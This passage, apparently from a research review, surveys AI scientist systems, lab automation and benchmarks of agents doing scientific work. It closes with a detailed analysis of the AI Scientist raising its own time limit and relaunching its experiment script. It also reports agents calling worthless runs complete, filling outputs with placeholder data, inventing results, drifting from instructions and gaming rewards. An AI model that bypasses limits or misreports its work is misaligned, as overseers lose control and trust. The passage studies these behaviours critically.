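E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

After the debate, A's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, E is A's expected score, and the constant K scales the change. With K = 32, a common value in chess, a new hypothesis rated 1,200 gains 16 points if it beats another rated 1,200, because its expected score was 0.5. If it beats one rated 1,400, it gains about 24 points, because its expected score was only 0.24.

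A high rating means that a hypothesis won debates that Gemini both conducted and judged. If Gemini is wrong about a drug, the same error can affect the proposal, the review and the debate. According to LabCritics' *Google DeepMind’s Co-Scientist Graduates from Research Demo to Nature Paper* (2026), Co-Scientist consults UniProt and ChEMBL, a database of drug-like compounds, and in some collaborations it calls AlphaFold. It can check some facts this way, but no database records whether a new hypothesis is true, so Gemini alone ranks the hypotheses.

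People still choose which ideas to test and run the tests. In an early trial on acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, Google's researchers showed experts Co-Scientist's 30 highest-ranked proposals. The experts chose five drugs for laboratory tests, and three of them killed leukaemia cells. Researchers at Stanford used Co-Scientist to identify the cancer drug vorinostat as a possible treatment for liver fibrosis, or scarring, and then tested it on miniature livers grown from cells.

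Co-Scientist calls AlphaFold and the databases as tools rather than replacing them, and it takes over only some of the reading and brainstorming that researchers used to do. A press release on Nature Asia, a site of the journal's publisher, likewise describes it as designed to assist researchers, not to replace them.

### Recipes for a furnace

In August 2026, Google extended Co-Scientist from hypotheses to experiments and writing papers. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the system in materials science, biology and computer science.

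The materials experiment concerned MXenes, extremely thin sheets of a metal combined with carbon or nitrogen. Chemists usually make them by etching a larger crystal with hazardous chemicals. The team wanted to make them more safely by chemical vapour deposition, in which gases react in a hot furnace and leave a solid film. The recipe is in effect a list of instructions for a machine, such as which gases to let in, how hot to run the furnace and for how long.

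Co-Scientist worked with a semi-automated furnace and designed a recipe with safer starting materials. This took 25 rounds of human feedback, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. The furnace then produced a layered material that resembles the intended MXene in key respects, but the team has not yet confirmed its atomic structure.

A second furnace experiment went faster. Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of the model for difficult reasoning, adapted existing types of recipes to the laboratory's equipment within minutes. The team then grew single-layer films of three semiconductors, each on the first attempt.

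People led the materials work and shared the biology work with Co-Scientist. In biology, the system predicted how colonies of engineered *E. coli* would spread at different doses of a chemical, and its predictions matched unpublished measurements. It worked autonomously only in computer science, where the experiment was entirely code. The method it found there, which used extra computing on each answer, beat six leading models on HealthBench, a test of medical answers.

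The language model wrote the furnace recipes, which had been the work of a materials scientist, not a narrow tool. The 25 rounds of feedback suggest that Co-Scientist has not replaced the scientist either.

A smaller Gemini system comes closer to replacing a program. *Quantitative control and recording of materials-synthesis processes using an automated experimentation platform* (2026) describes a laboratory whose devices change from one experiment to the next. Each change used to require adjusting the control code, which an agent using Gemini 3.5 Flash now writes. The agent's prompt contains each device's functions, specifications, communication protocol and commands.

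The agent must also write the procedure in JSON, a structured text format that software can check. The laboratory's software then displays the procedure, and the user can confirm it before anything runs. In this case, the agent replaces the old control script. The structured format restores some of the predictability of a BLAST report, although a correctly formatted procedure can still contain the wrong temperature.

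### Robots and instruments

Robin, from the non-profit FutureHouse, appeared in *Nature* in the same week as Co-Scientist. It combines agents that search the literature with one that writes code to analyse experimental data, while people do the laboratory work. FutureHouse used it to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed ripasudil, an existing eye drug, and a further experiment to find out how it works. Its analysis agent writes the scripts that a data analyst would otherwise have written, but those scripts still call standard statistical software.

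Eve, a robot scientist at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, is much older than these systems. The computer scientist Ross King and his colleagues built it for the early stages of drug discovery. Its robots tested chemical compounds, and a purpose-built learning program used the results to choose which to test next. Researchers at Chalmers have since added language models, which can propose hypotheses in words. These models add to Eve rather than replace it, because the physical tests still depend on specialised robots.

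The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes new inorganic materials, also depends heavily on specialised parts. It produced 36 of 57 target compounds, according to *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction*. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the laboratory uses a custom AI agent to interpret results and propose the next experiments. But such an agent is of little use if the furnace temperature readings are wrong. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review, points out that much of the autonomy in such laboratories comes from reliable schedulers, calibrated instruments and error handling designed for the field.

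General coding assistants have also begun to operate instruments. The first example many chemists saw was Coscientist (unrelated to Google's later system of a similar name), which used GPT-4 to search the internet, read equipment manuals and control laboratory robots. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes a research group of language models that studies tiny defects in diamond. GPT-6 acts as the principal investigator. GPT-6 Astra does calculations on a supercomputer through Codex, and Claude Fable 5 runs the experiment from the instrument's computer through Claude Code. Programmers also use Codex and Claude Code to write ordinary software.

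People assembled the apparatus and described its capabilities to the models. They also set up a separate safety agent with fixed limits, such as a maximum voltage and power. The general models took over planning and running the experiment, while the instrument remained as specialised as before.

A laboratory's equipment also limits which experiments an agent can run. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Self-Building Labs* that existing automated laboratories run only the procedures that engineers built them for, and that each new kind of experiment requires a lot of manual work. Given a scientific goal and the available equipment, their system designs the laboratory's layout, builds a simulated copy of the laboratory, and creates the robots' skills and the experimental workflow. The team tested it by making quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor crystals. The system takes over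 work from the engineers who set up a laboratory, but it still relies on robots and instruments that people developed. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that an open-ended automated scientist would eventually have to design new instruments as well.

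## How well general agents do scientific work

An agent can finish a task and still get it wrong, and a wrong report may read as well as a correct one. A test of an agent therefore has to measure whether the result is correct as well as whether the agent delivers one.

### The AI Scientist's peer-review test

Lu and colleagues submitted three of the AI Scientist's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Workshops run alongside the main conference and have lower standards for acceptance. This one was for papers on promising deep learning ideas that had not worked.

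The team gave this theme to the version without a template, and people picked the most promising outputs at each stage. This left three papers that suited the workshop, had working code that matched the idea, and were correctly formatted. Nobody edited the papers. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI system, but not which ones.

One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's usual acceptance threshold and put it in the top 45 percent of submissions. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, having decided beforehand to withdraw all three. The other two papers did not meet the bar for acceptance.

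The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, compared with 32 percent at the main conference. The team's own researchers also reviewed the papers and judged one good enough for the workshop and none good enough for the main conference. One success in three probably overstates the quality of a typical paper, because people chose the three from a larger set. Lu and colleagues correctly reply that, without this selection, the system would still have written these papers, along with others, at a higher total cost. However, someone would still have had to find the good paper among them.

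They also report that the papers improve with newer language models. This finding relies on the system's automated reviewer, which they tested on ICLR papers from 2025 that its language model could not have seen in training. They measured its balanced accuracy, the average of two shares: the accepted papers that it accepts and the rejected papers that it rejects. It scored 66 percent, the same as human reviewers in a 2021 experiment at another conference, but it made the opposite mistakes:

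| Reviewer | Accepted papers it would reject | Rejected papers it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 52% | 17% |
| Automated reviewer | 17% | 52% |

The automated reviewer was much more lenient towards weak papers, which is a serious flaw because the system it judges produces mostly weak papers.

### An independent evaluation in early 2025

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the older, template-based version of the AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana, using GPT-4o. The research topic was how to reduce the energy used by recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users. An undergraduate student wrote the template and ran the experiments.

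The AI Scientist had twelve ideas to test, ten of its own and two from the researchers. It rated all twelve as novel, although several were well known. Five experiments failed because of coding errors that it could not fix. In the others, its first round of edits added 8 percent to the template's code on average, and later rounds added much less, so the experiments stayed close to the template.

One of The AI Scientist's experiments ran without crashing but was wrong. Researchers often use cross-validation to estimate how well a program will perform on new data. They divide the data into several parts, then train the program several times and test it on a different part each time. One idea supplied to The AI Scientist was to save energy by adjusting the number of parts, called e. The AI Scientist meant to compare e = 2, 3, 4 and 5, but its code left e at 2 throughout. The AI Scientist also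 failed to rerun the standard method for comparison. The new method then appeared to perform better, which is impossible because it can only save energy.

The system wrote papers about all seven experiments that ran, and four of the papers contained incorrect or invented numbers. Its automated reviewer recommended rejecting all seven but missed the most serious errors. Beel and colleagues compared the papers to the work of a student rushing to finish an assignment. They were still impressed that a complete paper cost about $6 and took about 3.5 hours of human work.

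The evaluation used only one small dataset and one template, so the failure rate could be different with others. The language models in both this evaluation and the workshop test are also several generations old, and newer agents almost always finish.

### General and specialised agents compared

Some agents are built for science, with scientific tools and instructions in their harness. Comparing them fairly with general agents is hard, because an agent may win only by having access to a better collection of papers. To address this, Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) built *AstaBench*, a benchmark, or standard set of test problems, that gives agents the same search tools and records what they cost. It has more than 2,400 problems, from finding papers to carrying out a whole study. In October 2025 they reported on 57 agents, some general and some specialised, using models that are now at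 least a year old. They concluded that AI was still far from solving the problem of research assistance.

*BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, September 2026) is a more direct comparison. Its 16 tasks come from published biological studies and involve measuring something in microscope images, such as counting cells or tracking bacteria. The agent receives the raw images and a biologist's request, and chooses its own method. A program scores the output from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the correct result. Six agents attempted each task three times. All six used the same language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so only the harness differed.

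| Agent | Type | Mean score | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | General coding agent | 0.65 | $4.75 |
| Codex | General coding agent | 0.64 | $0.87 |
| DeepSeek Harness | General coding agent | 0.58 | $0.67 |
| Biomni | Biology agent | 0.57 | $0.51 |
| Agentic-J | Biology agent | 0.55 | $3.01 |
| CopilotJ | Biology agent | 0.50 | $0.38 |

A general agent had the best score, or shared it, on 14 of the 16 tasks. The biology agents were at some disadvantage because developers had designed some of them to work with a person who could correct them. The result therefore shows that a specialised harness did not help agents working alone, but not that general agents beat narrow tools, since none of the six agents was a narrow tool. Few narrow tools could do a whole task. Cellpose, for example, outlines the cells in an image, but a biologist still has to turn the outlines into an answer.

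Scores depended much more on the task than on the choice of agent. On three simple tasks with two-dimensional images, the best agents scored between 0.85 and 0.96. On the hardest task, involving small spots in three-dimensional images, no agent scored above 0.05. Detailed expert instructions made almost no difference on average, because they helped with some tasks and hurt with others. With one cheaper model, the instructions raised the score for tracking bacteria from 0.32 to 0.94 but lowered the score for counting cells from 0.83 to 0.42.

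The six agents delivered the required files in 278 of 288 runs, and the model provider's safety filter blocked six of the other ten. But 11 runs by Claude Code, Codex and Biomni delivered almost worthless files that scored below 0.1. Ten of these runs ended with a message from the model describing the task as complete.

In August 2026, Koch, Wassie and colleagues tested agents on longer analyses in *BixBench3*. An earlier version of their benchmark had 54 separate sets of data and questions, and a language model marked the free-form answers against an expert's solution, according to *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026). BixBench3 uses 20 complete biology studies, with an average of 67 gigabytes of raw data each. The instructions name the methods, and the agent has to reproduce 138 of the studies' results, such as tables of gene activity. A result passes if it is close enough to the published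 one to have the same biological meaning. The researchers set this threshold with the help of experts.

The best of 13 language models, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced 48 percent of the results in an average study. Three others, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, came within two percentage points of it. The models did much worse on studies with more than 100 gigabytes of data, averaging 10 percent. In the worst attempts, agents often gave up early, repeated the same failing step or filled the output with placeholder data. Some failures may be due to problems in the original papers, which can contain errors or leave out details of their methods. But the agents did not have to decide which analyses to run, which is often the harder part of a study.

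### Repeatable output and known error rates

If two biologists run the same version of BLAST with the same query, database and settings, they get the same alignments. One can therefore check the other's work, and if a result changes, they know the input or settings have changed.

Researchers can also measure how often a narrow tool is wrong by running it on examples with known answers. The Cell Tracking Challenge has for a decade used this method to rank programs that follow cells through a series of images. The measured error rate holds only for similar data, so a program that works well with one kind of microscope may do badly with another. A tool can also make the same mistake every time, as the script that always missed the same genes did. But a biologist who knows how often a tool fails, and on what data, can decide when to trust it.

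Agents are much less repeatable. For 40 percent of agent-task pairs in BIABench, the scores of three identical attempts differed by more than 0.2. Scores varied six times as much between attempts as between agents. Five of the six agents scored nearly the same when only their best attempt at each task was counted, so they differed mainly in how low their weaker attempts scored.

A biologist with a new set of images has no right answer against which to score an agent's three attempts, so Pan and colleagues looked for other signs of a good result. A language model rated how sensibly each agent had worked, including its choice of methods and its quality checks, but these ratings were barely related to the scores. Excluding runs that scored close to zero, the correlation was 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A human expert rated 20 of the runs, and those ratings were no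 better at predicting the scores. When an agent's three attempts at a task had different scores, the longest attempt was the best in 20 of 70 cases, slightly fewer than expected by chance.

Researchers can measure an agent's error rate too, for example with BIABench. But the rate applies to one combination of language model, harness and kind of task, and a company may replace the model within months. A laboratory can avoid some of this uncertainty by keeping the code an agent wrote and testing it on known examples, as it would any other narrow tool.

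### Research without a known answer

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions with no reference answer. They took the main questions from two machine learning papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet published, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training or found them online. Each agent wrote its own paper on a question, and the original authors graded it as conference reviewers would.

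One question was about the personas that language models can adopt, and the other was about how to detect changes in the data going into a certain kind of model. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model and a separate budget for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. But the original authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

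The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to those the authors had first considered. But they tested these hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave up too quickly. In the second study, the agent tried a few ways to detect a change using the model's internal signals. When none worked, it concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

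Both agents could ask for a review from a subagent, a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. The subagent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same problems as the human reviewers. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Neither started again with a new approach, although both had the time and money.

As the runs went on, the agents also stopped following some of their instructions, which Kirgis and colleagues call instruction drift. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a limit of nine, which is enough for NeurIPS to reject a paper without review. The agents were supposed to explore different approaches for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. One agent never used a paid review it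 had been told to get.

Kirgis and colleagues think the length of the runs is the cause. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long run the harness has to replace older text with a summary. The agent may then stop following instructions from the first day, even if it acknowledged them at the time.

The agents also managed their budgets poorly. Both left more than half of the $3,000 unspent, even though their instructions encouraged them to use it. When the team repeated the second study with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the agent spent everything in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Its paper had many of the same weaknesses.

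Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of their team were already known as sceptics about rapid AI progress, which could have affected the study's design. Some of the findings were favourable to the agents. There was no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a paper look better. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught the problem every time.

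### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) reported a much better result on a narrower part of research. It measures how well a model designs experiments and learns from the results when someone else has chosen the problem. The benchmark has eight tasks from AI development, such as selecting the data for training a language model. The tested model only describes experiments and reads the reports. A second agent, which always uses Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so the tested model's programming skill doesn't affect its score.

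Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a powerful processor for AI. The researchers recruited 24 human experts to do the same tasks under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and compared the models with the best human attempt. The result is a "compute multiplier":

M = (computing time the expert needs) / (computing time the model needs),

where both times are for reaching the same score. Suppose the expert's final score took all 40 hours and the model reached it in 20. Then M = 40/20 = 2. If the model did worse and ended on a score that the expert had passed after 10 hours, then M = 10/40 = 0.25.

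The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months.

Opus 5.5 is newer than the model Kirgis and colleagues used, but this explains only part of the difference between the two studies. Opus 4.8, whose papers the original authors rejected, had a multiplier of 0.84 in TasteVal, close to that of the best human experts. The model apparently chose experiments well when a program could score each attempt, usually within ten minutes, but not when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer.

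Jaffe and Sherburn tested this idea by hiding the scoring method in four of the tasks. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance. The human experts had been able to see the scoring method, so the lower figure may understate how well the model compares with them.

The models were also less careful with evidence than the best experts, who first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could easily mistake random variation for an improvement.

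None of the models came up with anything fundamentally new. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the submissions, and it found none with a component that wasn't already in the literature. Most of the better submissions combined known techniques. The human experts didn't invent anything new either, so these tasks may not require it.

### Right answers with wrong explanations

A scientist usually wants to know why a result holds, because the reason shows where else it will hold. *Position* (Eulig, June 2026) describes agents that found a correct result but explained it wrongly. The agents worked with a simulation of a light detector buried in ice. Their task was to tell electrons from muons, which are heavier relatives of electrons. Both give off light as they pass the detector, and the agents had to distinguish them by the photons' arrival times.

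One good way to tell muons from electrons is to calculate the share of photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first. A muon travels in a straight line, and the light from one short stretch of its path reaches the detector in a sharp early burst. An electron sets off a shower of other particles, whose light is spread over about 10 nanoseconds.

Five agents got the question with no hints. Three calculated a slightly different share, the fraction of photons that arrive in the first 20 to 25 percent of each event's total duration. At 10 metres this was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, so it did separate the two particles. The agents said the electron's compact shower produces a sharper early burst, but their own data showed the reverse, with 37 percent of the muon's photons arriving in the first nanosecond and only 17 percent of the electron's.

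The agents' measure worked for a different reason than the one they gave. Suppose an electron produces 100 photons, of which 95 arrive within 10 nanoseconds and the last arrives after 60. The first quarter of this event lasts 15 nanoseconds and includes at least 95 percent of the photons. If a muon produces ten photons over 12 nanoseconds, the first quarter lasts only 3 nanoseconds and might include half of them. The electron gets the higher value because it produces more photons, which makes it more likely that one will arrive very late and lengthen the event. At 25 metres, where both particles produce only about four photons, the measure was 0.51 for both and could not tell them apart. If the agents' explanation had been right, it should still have worked at that distance.

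The agents were more reliable when they had less to work out for themselves. All five agents whose instructions gave the correct measure calculated it properly and noticed that it became unreliable at 25 metres. The instructions for another five contained a false claim about electrons, and all five rejected it after looking at the data. But one of these then defended its own choice of measure with claims its data contradicted.

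In 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with two older Gemini models, the agent produced a result that held up but explained it incorrectly. Eulig acknowledges that there were too few runs to show how common the problem is. Each version of the instructions had five runs with Claude and one with each Gemini model, and Eulig alone decided which explanations were wrong.

Eulig recommends turning an agent's explanation into a prediction and testing that prediction under conditions the agent did not use as support, such as another distance. This exposed four of the seven wrong explanations. To expose the other three, Eulig had to calculate the correct measure and compare, which is possible only if somebody already knows it. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the runs, so it is not yet clear how well they would work on new runs.

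## The AI Scientist's edit to its time limit

In August 2024, the developers of the AI Scientist reported that it had tried to give its experiments more time by editing the code that limited them. Some readers took this as an early case of an AI system evading human control. Others thought the system had only changed a file it was supposed to change. The evidence consists of a paragraph in the 2024 paper, screenshots on a company blog and a statement the developers gave two years later. These accounts differ on details that affect how the episode should be interpreted.

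### The 2024 paper

The developers kept the AI Scientist's experiments small to save computing time. If one ran too long, Aider, the system's coding assistant, had up to four attempts to fix the code.

In a passage on safe code execution, Lu and colleagues describe unexpected edits by the system. In one run, it added a command that made the experiment file restart itself. This created more and more Python processes until a person had to intervene.

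In another run, the system edited the code to save a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained neural network, after every update step, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage. Researchers normally save checkpoints only occasionally, so that they can resume training after a crash. An update step is a single adjustment of the network's settings, and even a small training run can have thousands.

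The system also imported unfamiliar Python libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. When an experiment exceeded the time limit, the system sometimes tried to raise the limit instead of making the experiment faster. Lu and colleagues call this creative, but add that bypassing an experimenter's constraints has potential implications for AI safety.

The AI Scientist paper does not report how often the system edited its time limit, which language model did it or whether any experiment got the extra time. The four models tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, produced 412 ideas between them in two of the three research areas. Without a count of the edits, readers cannot tell whether the behaviour was rare (five edits, for example) or routine (a hundred).

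The same passage describes an unexpected edit that the developers liked. In one template, they had forgotten to create the folder for the results. In every successful run that led to a paper, The AI Scientist caught the resulting error and fixed it.

### Sakana AI's blog post

Sakana AI announced the AI Scientist on 13 August 2024 in a blog post with a section of "bloopers". The company wrote that the system sometimes tried to increase its chance of success by "modifying and launching its own execution script". When its experiments took too long, it "tried to modify its own code to extend the timeout period". Screenshots showed the two changes. The company added that a sandbox could reduce such problems.

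The news site Ars Technica used slightly different words, writing in its opening paragraph, which NISO's *Sakana's AI Scientist Creates a Stir!* (2024) reprints, that the system had attempted to modify "its own experiment code". The word "experiment" matters because the AI Scientist's "own code" could mean the harness, which decides when to stop an experiment, while its "experiment code" is a file that the developers gave it to edit. In the paper, Lu and colleagues write that the relaunching command was in the experiment file, but for the time limit they write only that the system tried to edit "the code".

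### The developers' account in 2026

Dharna and colleagues retell the episode in their collection of anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour. Two of them, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, also helped develop the AI Scientist, and the retelling includes a new statement from the developers. According to one screenshot's caption, the system changed the limit from two hours to four after an experiment hit it.

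Other details have changed since 2024:

| | 2024 paper | Sakana AI's blog | 2026 retelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | "Minimal direct sandboxing" | Suggests a sandbox as a remedy | A "controlled sandbox" |
| What the system edited to get more time | "The code" | "Its own code" | "Its own code" |
| Edits to the time limit | "Some cases" | One case described | One case described |
| New limit | Not given | Only in a screenshot | Four hours |
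| End of the relaunching run | A person intervened | Not given | The script crashed |

The difference over the sandbox matters most. Dharna and colleagues write that the AI Scientist sometimes targeted the sandbox, which suggests an attempt to break out of an isolated environment. But in 2024 the developers reported that the system had hardly any isolation and advised other users to add some. Both accounts could be true if the developers ran the whole system on an isolated machine while the code itself had few restrictions, but neither account mentions such a machine. The 2024 passage is the better evidence because the developers wrote it closer to the events, as a technical warning to people who might run the code.

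Dharna and colleagues were more careful with a story about GPT-4. In 2023, newspapers reported that the model had hired a person online to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots, and had lied about being a robot. Dharna and colleagues checked the evaluators' report and explain that researchers provided the account, suggested hiring someone and typed the messages, although the model came up with the lie itself. They do not correct the AI Scientist story in the same way, even though the system's code is public and a detailed objection appeared soon after the announcement.

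### Which file the system edited

A writer who goes by nostalgebraist raised the objection in the comments on Mowshowitz's *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* (2024), a post that presented the episode as a warning. He compared the screenshots with the code that Sakana AI had released.

That code keeps the experiment in experiment.py, the template file that Aider edits, and the harness in perform_experiments.py. The harness sends the prompts, runs experiment.py after each edit and stops it if it takes too long. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, the system cannot change the harness file and may not even be able to see it.

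The edit in the screenshot appears to be in experiment.py. The changed line compares the current time with a variable called og_t0, which the released templates use to record when an experiment started. The released harness times experiments in a different way. The model's note in the screenshot, which another commenter transcribed, also names experiment.py as the file to modify. If this is right, the AI Scientist edited the experiment's code, as it was supposed to, rather than its own.

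It is still unclear where the time limit came from. None of the released templates has one in that place, so nostalgebraist assumed that an earlier version did. The model could also have added the check itself in a previous attempt. None of the released logs matches the screenshots, so nobody outside the project can reconstruct the run from them. He asked the developers about it on GitHub, where they had published the code. Their 2026 statement repeats the phrase "own code" without naming a file, so it does not settle the question.

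He also looked for a rule that the system might have broken, but neither the prompts nor the comments in the released code contain an instruction to leave the time limit alone. The relevant prompt does not mention the limit. An earlier version of the code might have contained such a comment, but the available evidence suggests that the developers intended a limit that they never told the model to respect.

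A commenter whom the discussion counted among the pessimists about AI also agreed with the correction. He wrote that he had started a similar reply and stopped when he saw that nostalgebraist had already made the right points.

### A three-hour job with a two-hour limit

Suppose an experiment needs three hours (10,800 seconds) and the limit is two hours (7,200 seconds). The agent replaces 7,200 with 14,400, as in the screenshot. The effect depends on which program enforces the limit.

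If the limit is in experiment.py, the experiment checks its own running time. The original version would have stopped after 7,200 seconds, but the edited version allows 14,400, so the job finishes after 10,800.

If the harness enforces the limit, a separate process starts the experiment, times it and stops it after 7,200 seconds, whatever number the agent has written in experiment.py. The job then ends an hour before it would have finished.

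A system can also have both limits. Let T be the time the job needs, F the limit in the experiment file and H the limit in the harness. The experiment then runs for

t = min(T, F, H),

and it finishes only if neither limit is shorter than T. The agent can change F but not H.

| Where the limit is | Running time before the edit | Running time after the edit | Does the job finish? |
|---|---|---|---|
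| Experiment file only | min(10,800, 7,200) = 7,200 | min(10,800, 14,400) = 10,800 | Yes |
| Harness only | min(10,800, 7,200) = 7,200 | min(10,800, 14,400, 7,200) = 7,200 | No |
| Both | min(10,800, 7,200, 7,200) = 7,200 | min(10,800, 14,400, 7,200) = 7,200 | No |

In the first row, the edit uses an extra hour of the developers' computing time. If the agent made the same edit in every run, one idea could use up to 100 hours instead of 50. In the other two rows, the edit gains nothing and can still waste time. An agent that raises the number after every time-out will use up its five attempts, at two hours each, and have no result after ten hours.

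The developers wanted the agent to shorten the experiment. To fit this job into two hours, the agent would have had to cut a third of the computing, perhaps by training the network for fewer steps, which could have weakened the result. A human researcher might reasonably have asked for another hour instead, but the AI Scientist's pipeline had no step at which the agent could ask.

The example shows that a time limit does not constrain an agent that is free to edit it, though this could be inferred from the file permissions without running the system. In The AI Scientist, a language model actually made such an edit when nobody had asked for it or set up a test to provoke it. The case does not show that the system could get past a limit in a separate process, let alone escape from a sandbox, because none of the accounts describes a run that continued past two hours when the harness was supposed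 to stop it.

The relaunching script is better evidence that the developers temporarily lost control of a run, because a person had to step in. Even a limit in the harness may not stop such a script. If the harness stops only the process it started, any copies that process launched can keep running.

### Misunderstanding the task

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post compared the AI Scientist to a junior engineer. An inexperienced programmer may lengthen a failing test's time limit or change what the test checks, believing that the goal is to make it pass rather than to find out whether the code works.

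The comparison is based on the notes that the model wrote alongside its edits. In one note, the model wrote that run 2 had timed out after 7,200 seconds and proposed raising the limit or adding a way to handle time-outs. In the other, it explained that the relaunching command would start the next experiment automatically when the current one finished.

The relaunching may have come from a badly worded prompt. The developers wrote that after each change "we will run the command", and then gave the command that starts experiment.py. They added, in capital letters, that the proposed change must use this command format. They meant that the harness would run the file, so the edited version had to work with that command. As nostalgebraist points out, a model could easily take this to mean that its change had to include the command.

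The prompt explains the edit to the time limit less well. The model understood why the run had failed and knew that a higher number would allow a longer run. If it misunderstood anything, it was probably the purpose of the limit. The harness returned time-outs to Aider as errors to fix, and in ordinary programming, raising the limit is a common way to fix a time-out. The model may have thought the number was a bad setting rather than a decision about how much computing to use.

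Other errors by the AI Scientist make this kind of confusion plausible. Lu and colleagues report that it had trouble comparing the size of two numbers and frequently invented facts, such as what hardware it had used. A system that makes such mistakes may not have clearly distinguished the experiment from the harness.

### Indifference to an unstated limit

The model may also have recognised the limit as somebody's choice and changed it anyway, because nothing in its instructions told it to respect that choice. Programs that learn by trial and error often behave like this. People bring common sense to a task and respect many unwritten rules, as Dharna and colleagues point out, while an AI agent has to respect only the rules its developers built in.

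In one example, researchers trained programs to win small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The programs' rewards went up, and the researchers thought training was going well. But the programs had only learned to move their soldiers out of the area where the programs could control them. Outside it, the game's built-in AI took over and fought quite competently. The researchers had to change how the boundary worked.

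The StarCraft programs learned this because it brought them rewards. That explanation does not apply directly to the AI Scientist, which used existing language models that were not trained on the results of their experiments. Their habits came from earlier training, and the prompt asked for a working experiment. Still, like the StarCraft programs, the system got around a limit that its developers had expected it to work within.

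Creating the missing results folder and raising the time limit were both ways to repair code that had stopped a run, and nobody had asked for either. The developers were pleased with the first and worried by the second because they wanted the folder to exist and the limit to stay in place. The model could not have learned this difference from the released prompts. The checkpoints fit the same pattern if nobody had told the model that disk space was scarce.

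Of the three explanations, indifference accounts for the most behaviour with the fewest assumptions. It is hard to distinguish from misunderstanding, though, and both may have contributed. Repeating the run with a prompt that forbids the model from changing the two-hour limit could help identify the cause. If the edits stopped, the missing instruction was probably the cause. If the model still changed the limit, it would be ignoring an explicit rule, which would be more serious. The developers do not report such a test.

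### Resources as a means to a goal

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, saw the episode as an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims because these help with almost any goal. An agent built to cure a disease and one built to win at chess could both use more computing power, and neither can succeed if someone switches it off. In Mowshowitz's summary, the AI Scientist sought "More compute, more storage, more copies of itself" in order to write a paper.

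The edit to the time limit fits this description in a weak sense, because more time was a means to finishing the experiment and the system tried to get it. But a person who renews a library book also wants more time to finish something, and nobody would call that a drive to acquire resources. The system made its edits after particular experiments had run out of time, so they do not support the stronger claim that it seeks computing power more generally or would do so across many different tasks.

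The storage is a poor example of an AI acquiring resources. The checkpoints filled disk space the AI Scientist already had with copies of a network it did not need, and gave it no new space for other uses. To nostalgebraist, this was simply a stupid waste of time and storage.

The "copies of itself" were probably copies of the experiment, not of the AI Scientist. Lu and colleagues report that the command was in the experiment file, so it launched the experiment again. That file does not contain the language model that proposes ideas and writes code.

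Mowshowitz also quotes people who were less sure. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the long-term future, thought much depended on how well the system understood what it was trying to do. He asked how it scored on situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. A commenter replied that such models were generally bad at this and called the post overconfident, given how few details were available.

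Sandberg compared the episode to EURISKO, a program from the late 1970s that could modify its own rules, and said that self-modifying systems are hard to keep stable. The comparison is weaker if the AI Scientist changed only experiment.py, because it would not have changed its own instructions or harness.

Another researcher, known as Davidad, recalled a prediction by Nate Soares, a prominent writer on AI risk. Soares expected agents under time pressure to learn to manage their memory better, and from this to learn about resources, then power-seeking and finally deception. The AI Scientist could not have gone through that process during its runs because, although it could read its notes and earlier results, its language model was not being trained on them.

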